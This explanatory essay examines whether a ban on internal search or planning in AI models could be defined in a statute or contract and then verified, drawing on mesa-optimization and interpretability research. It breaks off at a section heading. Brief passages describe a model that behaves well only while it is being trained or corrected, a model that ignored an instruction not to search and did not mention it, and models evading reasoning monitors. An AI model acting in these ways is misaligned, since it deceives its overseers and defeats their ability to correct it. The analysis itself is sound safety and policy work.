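# Defining and verifying a ban on internal search and planning in AI models

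## What a ban on internal planning would say

A ban on internal planning is a rule, in a statute, a licence or a contract, that forbids an AI model to arrive at its outputs by searching among alternatives. The idea comes out of a worry in AI safety research: training might produce a neural network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and the goal might not be the one its developers had in mind. Some researchers have proposed legal limits on certain planning agents. In its plainest form a ban would fit in one sentence:

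> The model shall not perform internal search or planning.

The scope of this specimen clause depends on what happens inside a trained network and on what counts as "internal".

### Memorised turns and compared routes

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose how to score the network's performance, and a training procedure, usually gradient descent, sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this procedure the base optimizer, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The developers don't choose the method the trained network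 uses to score well.

Suppose a developer trains a network on a single maze. The network receives the layout and its current square, and must output the next turn. Training could produce weights that store the correct turn for each square. The network would then be a heuristic policy, a learned mapping from situations to responses that compares no alternatives when it runs. Training could also produce weights that extend several routes from the current square, drop those that hit walls, and output the first step of the shortest route to the exit. A network that does this is a learned optimizer. (Hubinger and colleagues call it a "mesa-optimizer", and their definition also requires the network to represent its objective explicitly.) Search means generating or comparing candidate options and selecting among them by a criterion. Planning is search over sequences of future actions or outputs,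 using predictions of their consequences.

The two networks make identical turns in the training maze, but if we move one wall, the first network runs into it while the second goes around. But a heuristic policy can do much better than a stored list. The rule "keep your right hand on the wall" involves no comparison of routes, yet it leads out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. Getting out of an unfamiliar maze therefore doesn't prove that a network is searching.

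Why would gradient descent ever arrive at a path-finder that nobody asked for? One reason is brevity. Listing every turn of a long maze takes a lot of information, and a general method for finding paths takes fairly little, so a training procedure with a bias towards simple solutions might land on the general method even when it has only ever met one maze. Another is variety. Hubinger and colleagues put this in a small formula. Let $P$ be the total optimization power of the base optimizer, measured in bits (one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities), and let $N$ be the number of different situations the network must handle, each needing its own policy. Let $x$ be the power that the network itself applies in each situation when it runs, and $f(x)$ what the base optimizer must spend to find a network capable of that. Each situation then receives

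$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and training favours whichever $x$ makes this largest. With invented numbers: take $P = 1000$, and suppose a network that does 10 bits of its own search costs 500 to find. For 10 situations, pure tuning gives each one 100 bits and the searching network gives only 60. For 1,000 situations, tuning gives 1 bit each and the searching network gives 10.5. The paper itself calls this a toy model with questionable simplifying assumptions. It also names cases that pull the other way. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because simple rules play it perfectly, and where developers spend vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, as they did with many models of 2019, most of the work probably stays with the base optimizer. Still, trained path-finders do exist: *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban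 that extends candidate paths and keeps the strongest.

### Why anyone would forbid a learned optimizer

A path-finder needs a criterion for a good path, and training sets that criterion only indirectly. Evan Hubinger gave an example on the podcast AXRP. A developer trains a model on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and rewards it for reaching the exit. "Reach the exit" and "reach the green arrow" earn the same reward on every training maze. The developer then deploys the model in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If the model learned the second criterion, it will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Unlike a model that gets lost, it will reach the wrong target more reliably as its search improves. In the extreme case, a model with the wrong criterion heads for the exit during training only to avoid being corrected, and changes course once nobody is correcting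 it. In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two dangers. A system might carry out powerful optimization that its programmers never intended, and it might optimize for something other than what they specified. Both dangers would disappear if developers could stop training from producing learned optimizers at all. The paper mentions this possibility, and the specimen clause would make it a legal duty. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that their central assumption is uncertain, because nobody knows whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

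### Three places where planning can happen

The maze path-finder does its comparing out of sight, within the network's arithmetic. Language models offer two further places.

**Inside a forward pass.** A forward pass is one run of a network from its input to its next output, which for a language model is one token (a word or a piece of one). The input passes through a stack of layers, probably around 100 in the largest current models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, and everything between the first and last layers is lists of numbers. Language models do some preparation for later words within a forward pass. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. In the 14-billion-parameter model,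 they found internal features representing "accountant" that pushed the output towards "an". When they switched such features off, the model did worse on the "an" sentences. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyme word before it writes the line leading up to it.

It is unclear how common this is. The models Hanna and Ameisen studied often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined three families of open models at the line break before the second line of a couplet. The largest model in each family contained information about the coming rhyme at that point, but only Gemma-3-27B used it to produce the rhyme. Having a word ready in advance is also simpler than comparing routes through a maze, so whether the "accountant"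 case counts as planning depends on the definition.

**In the written chain of thought.** A chain of thought is the text a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. Each token goes back in as input for the next forward pass, so the model can build on earlier steps and take far more of them than one pass allows. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave commercial models pictures of 100 mazes and varied how much they could reason before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 15 with reasoning switched off, and 8 of those were test mazes with few or no walls. It solved 92 at low reasoning effort and 96 at medium effort. Where the reasoning is readable, as with Anthropic's Claude models, the model tries a path, hits a wall, backs up, tries another and compares lengths. The paper calls this "effectively BFS in prose", after breadth-first search, a standard path-finding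 algorithm. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct. It consists of the rise in scores with more reasoning and the model's failures on larger mazes, some of which ended at the token limit.

How much planning a model does internally rather than in writing depends on the difficulty of the task. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) discusses experiments in which models that output a path directly did about as well on small mazes as models trained to write out the search, but fell further behind as the mazes grew. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly distinguishes tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. It also warns that the written record is incomplete, so a model that writes out a plan may also be planning internally.

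**The search can run in an outside program that calls the model.** *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at Google DeepMind. Ordinary software keeps a tree of possible chess positions. At each step it picks a promising branch, calls the model to get the legal moves and their estimated chances of winning, adds the results to the tree and updates the estimates for earlier positions. It plays the best move after considering about a hundred to a thousand, and with that much search the system reached Grandmaster strength. The model on its own only lists and rates the moves in a single position, so removing the outer program would remove the tree search without changing any of the model's weights.

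### How far the specimen clause reaches

The scope of the clause depends heavily on the word "internal", and technical usage doesn't settle what it means. Ma and Rui use "hidden planning" to mean planning in a network's activations, as opposed to chain of thought. Schultz and colleagues use "internal search" to mean that a model writes out the search tree as text, within a single call and with no outside program. A developer and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether a written chain of thought is internal, and each could cite a paper in support. "The model" is also ambiguous. It could mean only the network, which would leave the chess program outside the clause, or the product that a customer uses, which would include the program.

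The table applies three readings of the clause to the examples so far.

| System | Forward pass only | Forward pass and written text | All three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network with memorised turns | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Maze network that compares routes in its activations | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Language model that prepares "accountant" before writing "an" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
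| Reasoning model that writes out and compares routes | Allowed, unless it also searches in its activations | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Chess model that an outside tree search calls | Allowed, unless it also searches in its activations | Allowed, with the same exception | Forbidden |

The widest reading would cover most of the leading systems of 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), "reasoning" systems have become mainstream, and they get better results in mathematics, coding and science by generating and comparing several answers in the chain of thought before giving a final one. This is deliberate search in the ordinary sense of the word. A developer who signed the clause on this reading would have to switch the reasoning off, and GPT-5.5's fall from 92 mazes to 15 gives a rough idea of how much performance would be lost on one narrow task.

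Telling the model to stop may not be enough either. Rodríguez Salgado tried a prompt that forbade converting the maze into a grid or searching step by step in text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still mapped the grid and enumerated paths, without mentioning that it was breaking the instruction. The result covers one model on a small set of mazes and comes from a preprint by an independent researcher, but the prompt is about as close to the specimen clause as any in the experimental literature.

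Under the narrowest reading, the ban would allow all of that and forbid only planning inside the forward pass, which is closest to what Hubinger and colleagues were worried about. People can't read that planning directly. A monitor can at least examine written reasoning, which is why OpenAI describes keeping it monitorable as a core goal of its research. OpenAI also concedes, however, that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions.

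### The argument against the clause

One line of argument holds that no choice of reading would rescue the specimen clause. It has four steps.

1. An enforceable prohibition needs a description by which a regulator or a court can sort cases into permitted and forbidden.
2. "Internal search or planning" has no such description.
3. No inspection or test can show that a model does none of it.
4. So the rule must attach to something measurable that stands in for internal planning.

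Hubinger and colleagues made an earlier version of the second and third steps in the 2019 paper. They wrote that it would be hard to evaluate whether a given model is an optimizer, because neural networks have limited interpretability and "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. This is a weaker claim than the one in the argument, and researchers have since spent seven years working on how to interpret networks.

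The steps can fail separately. The first is a claim about law, and a critic can point out that courts apply loose standards such as "reasonable care" every day. The second is about concepts, and a definition that sorted the awkward cases, including "accountant", in a way most experts accepted would refute it. Even a perfect definition would not refute the third step, because one could know exactly what search is and still have no way to find it in billions of weights. The third step also involves showing that search is absent, which is harder than showing that it is present. One clear instance of a model comparing routes proves a breach, but a clean result on a million inputs doesn't establish what the model will do on the next one. As Hubinger pointed out on AXRP, behaviour on the training examples cannot distinguish a model with an internal objective from a bundle of heuristics that gives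 the same outputs. A defender of the clause could answer that many prohibitions work by punishing breaches once they are discovered, without requiring anyone to prove innocence in advance.

The fourth step depends on the other three and on finding a useful stand-in. Two candidates are a threshold on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and an architectural limit on how long a computation may run without passing through a step people can read. Both are easier to check than whether a model plans, but both would misclassify some systems. For example, the maze path-finder is small enough to pass any compute threshold aimed at large models, while an enormous network that runs only on heuristics would fail.

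## Definitions of search, planning and optimization

The second step of the argument is that no description of "internal search or planning" would let a regulator or a court sort models into permitted and forbidden. There are candidate definitions, which are either mechanistic, depending on how a system computes its outputs, or behavioural, depending only on what the system does. Researchers wrote nearly all of them to study AI systems rather than to regulate them, so they need to be tested on difficult cases before anyone puts them in a contract.

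### Searching a space of options

The specimen clause is worded most like the mechanistic definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. They treat this as a fact about the system's internal structure, which behaviour alone can't establish. They give the example of a bottle cap, which is very good at keeping water in a bottle because its designer optimized it for that, but isn't an optimizer itself because it runs no algorithm.

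A lookup table, like the bottle cap, is not an optimizer. A tic-tac-toe program could look up a perfect reply to every position in a prewritten list and never lose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues state in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that a model which learns the correct output for every input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer. A program that finds the same replies by playing out every continuation is an optimizer under the definition, even though the two programs make the same moves in every game.

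On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why he and his co-authors defined an optimizer by its internal structure, which means behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is one. He called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and said they wanted to know how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Gradient descent favours some internal structures over others, so estimating that likelihood requires saying what an optimizer looks like inside. This is a good reason for a research definition, but the term still lacks a precise boundary, as the 2019 paper acknowledges.

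The definition of search is hard to apply to image classifiers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a standard network that takes a picture of a handwritten digit, gives each of the ten possible digits a confidence score, and answers with the highest-scoring one. Taken literally, the definition counts this as a search over ten options. A language model does much the same with its whole vocabulary whenever it produces a token. Yet Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers do not in general perform optimization, and nobody would sign the specimen clause in order to ban them. There must therefore be a difference between ranking a fixed list and searching a space that the definition leaves out.

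A harder case is a game-playing network that estimates the final score each available move would lead to, then plays the move with the highest estimate. Researchers have argued over whether such a network is an optimizer. It estimates the same quantity its developers rewarded, so it comes close to representing an objective. But it doesn't simulate any of the moves before choosing one.

The words "explicitly represented" are also hard to define. Li and colleagues faced the same problem in defining a "world model" inside a network. If any function may be used to read the network's activations, then almost any network contains a model of almost anything, because the function itself can compute the model. Li and colleagues therefore fix a list of "simple" functions in advance, such as linear ones, and count only what those functions can extract. A definition of an explicitly represented objective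 would need a similar list, and two experts with different lists could reach opposite verdicts on the same network. Li and colleagues also leave aside whether a network simulates the results of actions. They say that testable criteria for this would be extremely useful, and a definition of planning would need them.

Another objection is that even a precise definition would single out the wrong systems. The maze model that heads for the green arrow instead of the exit doesn't have to compare routes to do so. A large set of learned reflexes that amount to "go towards green things" could also take it to the arrow, and the specimen clause would allow such a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a general version of this point in *Optimization* (2008). He argued that if an AI outputs a sequence of actions that destroys humanity, it makes no difference that someone considers the AI merely mechanical and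 "not really intelligent".

Hubinger in effect replies that searchers and bundles of heuristics generalize differently, as the two maze networks do when a wall moves. This argument is convincing for a network that memorized a maze, but less so for one with billions of weights, whose heuristics may cover most of the inputs it will ever receive.

### Measuring results instead

If results are what matter, a definition could measure them directly. Yudkowsky proposed a way to do so in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. One then works out how small a target the system hit:

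$$\text{bits of optimization} = \log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached}}$$

A maze with ten forks, each offering two ways on, has $2^{10} = 1024$ routes. If exactly one is the shortest way out, a program that compares routes and takes the shortest has reached an outcome in the best 1/1024 of the possibilities, so it scores 10 bits. A lookup table that stores the ten correct turns also scores 10 bits, as does someone who flips a coin at each fork and happens to take the same route. The score from a single run therefore doesn't distinguish the three, and repeated runs would distinguish only the coin-flipper, who would usually score lower.

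The score also depends on how we set up the problem. If four routes reach the exit and we don't care which is shortest, the same walk scores 8 bits. If half of the 1024 routes run into a wall and we leave them out of the count, finding the shortest route scores 9 bits. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody will be able to calculate the exact score for the vast majority of real-world problems, and he presents it as an ideal against which to judge rougher methods.

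*Optimization* suggests dividing the score by the resources used, and treats the result as a measure of intelligence. This makes the score an even worse basis for a ban on search, because a table lookup takes almost no computation at run time and so would score far higher than a program that searches. To avoid this, one would have to count the work of compiling the table as part of the resources used. That places the search in the model's maker rather than in the model, as Hubinger and colleagues do with the bottle cap.

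Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization by robustness rather than improbability. He calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, even when disturbed along the way. His main example is a short program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent, starting from a guess. If someone pauses the program and overwrites the current guess with another number, it still arrives at 1.41421 once resumed. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

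Under Flint's definition, a ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, because it rolls to the bottom from wherever one puts it. A tree qualifies too, since it grows back after losing branches. A satellite doesn't, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A network that identifies faces in a single pass doesn't qualify either. Flint describes the difference between optimizing and non-optimizing systems as a gradient of increasing robustness, not a sharp line.

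Flint's definition applies to whole systems, such as the ball together with the valley. He argues that the question of which part is "the optimizer" often has no answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star is the one orbiting. This makes the definition hard to use in a rule that covers only the model. A network that writes one token and stops would probably not meet the definition, but the same network with the same weights might meet it once a developer connects it to a web browser and lets it retry until it succeeds.

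Both of these measures need someone to say what the system is aiming at. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to infer that from behaviour. They compare two explanations of what a system did. The "device" explanation describes its responses directly: in this situation it does that. The "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action for it. The observer gives the two explanations equal odds at the start, works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

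$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

As an invented example, if the agent explanation gives the observed moves a probability of 1/100 and the device explanation gives them 1/900, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.9. Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The possible goals are the four balloons, and the possible devices are rules that pick a move from the last move and the type of cell straight ahead. One of these rules is a wall-follower, much like the right-hand rule for mazes. Because there are about $10^{14}$ rules, the chance of guessing the matching one is far smaller than the one-in-four chance of guessing the right balloon. A triangle that heads efficiently for the red balloon in many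 kinds of situation therefore soon looks like an agent.

The method deliberately ignores how the system works. Orseau and colleagues point out that part of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level without any tree search. They call this part entirely reactive but say it still strongly invites a description in terms of goals. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights, which would fill volumes. This result is wrong for enforcing the specimen clause, which is meant to allow reactive networks.

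The verdict also varies with the observer's assumptions. In one version of the method, the observer penalizes device explanations that take long to compute. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, and they suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. This fix is reasonable in a research paper, but in a contract dispute each side's expert could choose a different penalty.

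MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the same idea into a scale. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a goal $U$ and behaviour $\pi$, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

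The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The candidates $\pi'$ are models of something pursuing $U$, one for each level of competence, and each is as random as its level permits. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where "maximum entropy" refers to using the most random model at each level.

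In their example, a mouse in the middle of a grid sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Random guessing predicts each move with an average log-probability of −0.69. The best cheese-seeking model raises this to −0.50, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because "the mouse is avoiding cheese" predicts its moves just as well.

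MEG depends only on a system's decisions and the circumstances in which it makes them. The tic-tac-toe table and a searching program that plays identical moves must therefore get the same score. A thermostat can also score 0.69, like the perfect mouse. Its situations are "too cold" and "too warm" instead of "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right", and its options are heating on and heating off, but the calculation is the same.

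All of these measures face the problem that one can always invent a goal that a system achieves perfectly, namely to do whatever it does. *Defining optimization*, a page from an online research wiki, says that this isn't a serious threat but that a good definition has to deal with it. It also notes that most definitions would cover very simple processes that few people find interesting, such as a ball rolling downhill. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to cases where nobody knows the goal by trying a class of goals and keeping the best fit. If the class is wide enough to include "do whatever it does", every deterministic system gets the highest score. If it is narrow, a model pursuing a goal that nobody thought of can get a low score, and such goals were the original reason for worrying about learned optimizers.

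*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2025 reply to MacDermott and colleagues, finds conceptual and technical problems in their definition. It adds that mechanistic accounts also have trouble drawing boundaries, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. That conclusion applies only partly to search. Whether a program expands a tree of chess positions is a fact about its code, whatever one thinks about its goals. But the specimen clause has to work on neural networks, where nobody wrote the relevant code.

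### Working definitions from interpretability

Researchers who look for planning inside language models need definitions they can apply to activations. Their definitions are narrower than the ones above and include a procedure for applying them.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, define two properties. The planning horizon is how far ahead the model's processing of a prompt carries information about its later decisions. To measure it, they compress all the activations from the prompt into one of a fixed set of codes, and compress the final activations behind each later token in the same way. They then calculate the mutual information between the codes, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

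$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If the two codes are independent, the result is zero. If there are four equally likely codes and each code for the prompt always occurs with the same code for the later token, the result is 2 bits. A result that falls to zero after a token or two indicates a short horizon, and one that stays high indicates a long horizon.

Their other property is branch awareness, which concerns alternatives. They give the model a graph with two correct paths from start to finish and a decoy path, none of which share intermediate steps. After the model has answered with one correct path, they check whether its earlier activations contain more information about the correct path it didn't use than about the decoy:

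$$\frac{I(\text{activations};\ \text{unused correct path})}{I(\text{activations};\ \text{decoy path})} > 1$$

A long horizon alone is weak evidence of planning. When a model recites a memorised poem, its activations at the title could reveal a good deal about the tenth line, even though the model compares no options. Branch awareness is closer to search, because comparing options requires representing more than one. But it shows only that information about the alternative is present, and the model may never have scored the two paths against each other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they use it only to compare results within the same experiment.

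Ma and Rui define two conditions for rhyming couplets. A point in the network (a particular layer at a particular token) holds a planning-compatible representation if a probe, a small model trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity, can identify the coming rhyme word from it substantially better than from other positions. The same point is a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from a run heading for a different rhyme shifts the output substantially towards that rhyme. The second, stricter condition matters because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it writes.

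The model that prepares "accountant" before writing "an" is planning by the spirit of the causal test, because its features for the later word affect which article it writes. It is not planning by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, at least on that evidence, because having one word ready involves no comparison with others. The specimen clause left this case unclear, and it remains unclear because two serious definitions give opposite answers.

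Both of Ma and Rui's conditions depend on the word "substantially", which their definitions don't quantify. Both also require the tester to know what to look for. Rhyme is convenient to test because the first line of a couplet determines it, but a regulator checking for plans of an unknown kind has no similar clue about what to look for.

### When a network fits a model to its prompt

Another borderline case is learning from examples in a prompt. A language model given a few worked examples can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that some transformers (the type of network behind current language models) do this by running a small training procedure inside the forward pass. They described such networks as mesa-optimizers.

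Suppose a prompt shows that 1 goes with 2 and that 2 goes with 4, and asks what goes with 3. One approach is to assume a rule of the form $y = wx$, start with $w = 0$, and take one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared error on the two examples. With a step size of 0.2, this gives $w = 0.2 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 2$, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

Another approach never mentions $w$. It takes the answers from the examples, weights each according to how strongly its input matches the new one, and adds them up: $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$. This is what a simplified attention layer does, attention being the part of a transformer that lets one token draw on others. The two methods agree because they are the same formula with the brackets in different places:

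$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x \;=\; \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the examples, and $x$ is the new input. The left side adjusts a parameter to reduce an error. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search a space of parameters in this way. The right side is a weighted sum and compares no alternatives. Both descriptions are complete and correct, so no further fact about the computation could decide whether the layer is searching. This is a deeper problem than not being able to see inside a network, because someone who could see everything still wouldn't know whether the clause applies.

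Later researchers disputed how widely the finding applies. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues argued that it depends on conditions that don't hold for language models trained on natural text, and found that such models respond differently from gradient descent to changes such as the order of the examples. Deqing Fu and colleagues found that transformers solving this kind of problem look more like Newton's method, a faster optimization algorithm. The clause might not cover ordinary language models if the first objection is right, but the second wouldn't exempt them, because Newton's method is also optimization.

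In some networks the designers build the update rule in deliberately. A DeltaNet layer keeps a table of numbers $S$ as its memory. For each token it computes a key $k$ (what to file the information under), a value $v$ (what to store) and a rate $\beta$. It looks up what the memory currently returns for that key and corrects part of the error:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^{\top}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is one half and the memory returns 4 for a key of length one when it should return 10. It will return 7 after one correction, and 8.5 after a second correction on the same pair. Each correction is one step of gradient descent on the squared error. In MesaNet, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced in 2025, the layer solves for the best fit to all the input so far instead of taking one step.

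Hubinger and colleagues anticipated networks like these. They mention designs with a tree search or gradient descent built in, and call one of them an optimizer by design. It would not be a mesa-optimizer in their sense, because that term covers optimization that the training procedure found by itself. The specimen clause, "The model shall not perform internal search", applies whether or not anyone intended the search, so on a broad reading of "search" it forbids DeltaNet. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* suggests that hard-coding some optimization into a network might make learned optimizers less likely, because there would be less need for the network to learn its own. The clause might forbid this hard-coding too.

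### Five systems under every definition

The table applies the definitions to a thermostat, a tic-tac-toe lookup table, a chess network that learned to imitate a search engine, a transformer that performs gradient descent on examples in its prompt, and layers with a built-in update rule. Only some of the verdicts come from the definitions' original sources. The others follow from applying the definitions as written.

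| Definition | Thermostat | Tic-tac-toe lookup table | Chess imitator | Gradient descent on the prompt | DeltaNet, MesaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search with an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | No | Depends on what training produced | Depends on how one describes the arithmetic | Yes, by design |
| Optimization power in bits (*Measuring Optimization Power*) | A few bits | Same as a searcher with the same moves | Many bits | More bits for better predictions | More bits for better predictions |
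| Robust movement towards a target (*The ground of optimization*) | Yes, together with the room | Yes, together with the game, if it covers every position | Yes, together with the game | No for a single step, unclear for several | Yes for DeltaNet, which repairs errors when a key recurs |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | About even | Depends on which short rules count as devices | Agent | About even | About even |
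| Goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | Up to the maximum for its decisions | Same as a searcher with the same moves | High | High, for the goal of predicting well | High, for the same goal |
| Planning horizon and branch awareness (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Only in comparison with other results | No verdict on the update itself | No verdict on the update itself |
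| Causally active planning site (Ma and Rui) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Only if the tester names a future move to look for | No verdict on the update itself | No verdict on the update itself |

Orseau and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "if it's colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple explanations of what it does. Measured in bits, a thermostat that holds a room in the right one of 32 possible one-degree bands scores $\log_2 32 = 5$. Some modern heating controls use a weather forecast to simulate several heating schedules and choose the cheapest. Engineers call this method model-predictive control, and it is planning in any ordinary sense of the word. A ban covering all software would forbid this kind of heating control and might permit a network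 that plays chess better than almost any human.

One such network is a transformer that Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained in 2024 on chess positions evaluated by Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. The network receives a position and rates the moves in a single pass, without tree search. The researchers first titled their paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* and later changed the title to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, so they described the same network first as working without search and then as a kind of planning. "Amortized" means that the planning took place beforehand, in the engine.

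The new title may not be an overstatement. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that an ordinary network would have to learn something like an internal tree search to play chess well, and Ma and Rui cite evidence of look-ahead inside another chess-playing network. A network that imitates a searcher can't rely on a table of the searcher's answers, because most positions in the middle of a game are new. It must have learned something general, though that could be a very large stock of heuristics.

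Together, the behavioural definitions ban far too much. They cover thermostats, complete lookup tables and reactive game-players, because a system can meet them without using search. They also miss some planners. A model that compares a hundred routes and chooses badly scores few bits of optimization. A model that plans towards a goal the tester hasn't listed can look random, and a model that hides its goal during testing will look as if it pursues an approved goal.

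The mechanistic definition does better on thermostats and tables. It fails on the systems in the right-hand columns, where it bans a method of storing information, and on the chess imitator, which it may allow however strong the imitator gets. The definitions from interpretability mostly don't settle whether a system is banned. They suit language models on tasks where the tester knows in advance what a plan would contain. That is fine for an experiment but leaves most of a model's behaviour uncovered.

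### Setting a threshold

Laws often deal with vague concepts by setting a number. Choosing 18 as the age of adulthood is arbitrary, but the rule is clear and most people accept it. Could the parties do the same for planning and forbid, say, more than 10 bits of optimization?

They could, and the rule would be clear, but it would not distinguish search from other ways of producing the same behavior. A limit of 10 bits forbids a lookup table whenever it forbids a searcher that makes the same moves. The score also depends on the choice of task. MEG adds up over decisions, so larger decision problems allow higher scores, as MacDermott and colleagues note. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 on one choice and about 1.9 on ten separate choices of the same kind, while the perfect mouse scores 0.69 on a single choice. A limit of 1 would therefore forbid the less accurate mouse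 when it is tested on ten choices and allow the perfect mouse when it is tested on one. Dividing by the number of decisions would fix this example, but then a model that plans brilliantly at one point and acts routinely for the next thousand steps would pass.

Mutual information is no better as a measure. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that its absolute value can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes in their compression, so the maximum is 2 bits with four codes and 10 bits with 1,024. If the limit were 3 bits, the tester could make any model comply by choosing four codes.

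A high score is not necessarily good evidence of an optimizer, because what it implies about the system depends on what else might have produced it. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a 10-bit result counts against the presence of an optimizer if any real optimizer would have managed 100 bits, even though chance alone would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

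A mechanistic threshold looks more promising, but it can't rely on the number of candidates alone, because a language model ranks tens of thousands of tokens at every step, while the chess program built around a language model reached Grandmaster strength while simulating far fewer positions per move. A narrower threshold could require that the model internally represent at least two alternative sequences of three or more future actions, assign each a value based on its predicted result, and select its output according to those values.

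This would sort most of the hard cases sensibly. A simple thermostat and a lookup table would pass. So would the digit classifier, which predicts no consequences, and the model that prepares "accountant", which considers only one word as far as anyone has shown. DeltaNet and gradient descent on the prompt would also pass, because they adjust a memory or a rule and don't compare courses of action. The maze network that compares routes would fail. Step 2 is therefore too strong as it stands. A usable description is possible, at least on paper, but there is no agreement on one.

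The narrower definition covers fewer models. It permits a model that looks two moves ahead and forbids one that looks three moves ahead, though nobody has evidence that danger begins at three. It also permits a heuristic policy of any strength, including one that steers skilfully towards the wrong goal. Whether this is a serious gap depends on whether search is what makes a wrong goal dangerous, which is unsettled. The parties would also have to agree on a definition of "represents", probably as Li and colleagues do, by listing the permitted ways to read the activations.

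The narrower definition gives a clear test for the chess imitator, which counts as searching if it holds several lines of play in its activations and evaluates them. The difficulty is in applying the test. The imitator's moves don't show whether it does this, and neither does the fact that it learned from a chess engine that searches, so someone has to examine the network's internals.

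## Writing the ban into a statute or a contract

To apply the specimen clause to the chess imitator, a court would have to decide what "internal search or planning" means and then find out whether the network does it. Step 1 of the argument, that an enforceable ban needs a usable description, concerns the first of these tasks. Courts apply the "reasonable care" standard without such a description. Whether they could do the same here depends on whether the clause appears in a criminal statute, a civil regulation or a contract.

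### Rules and standards

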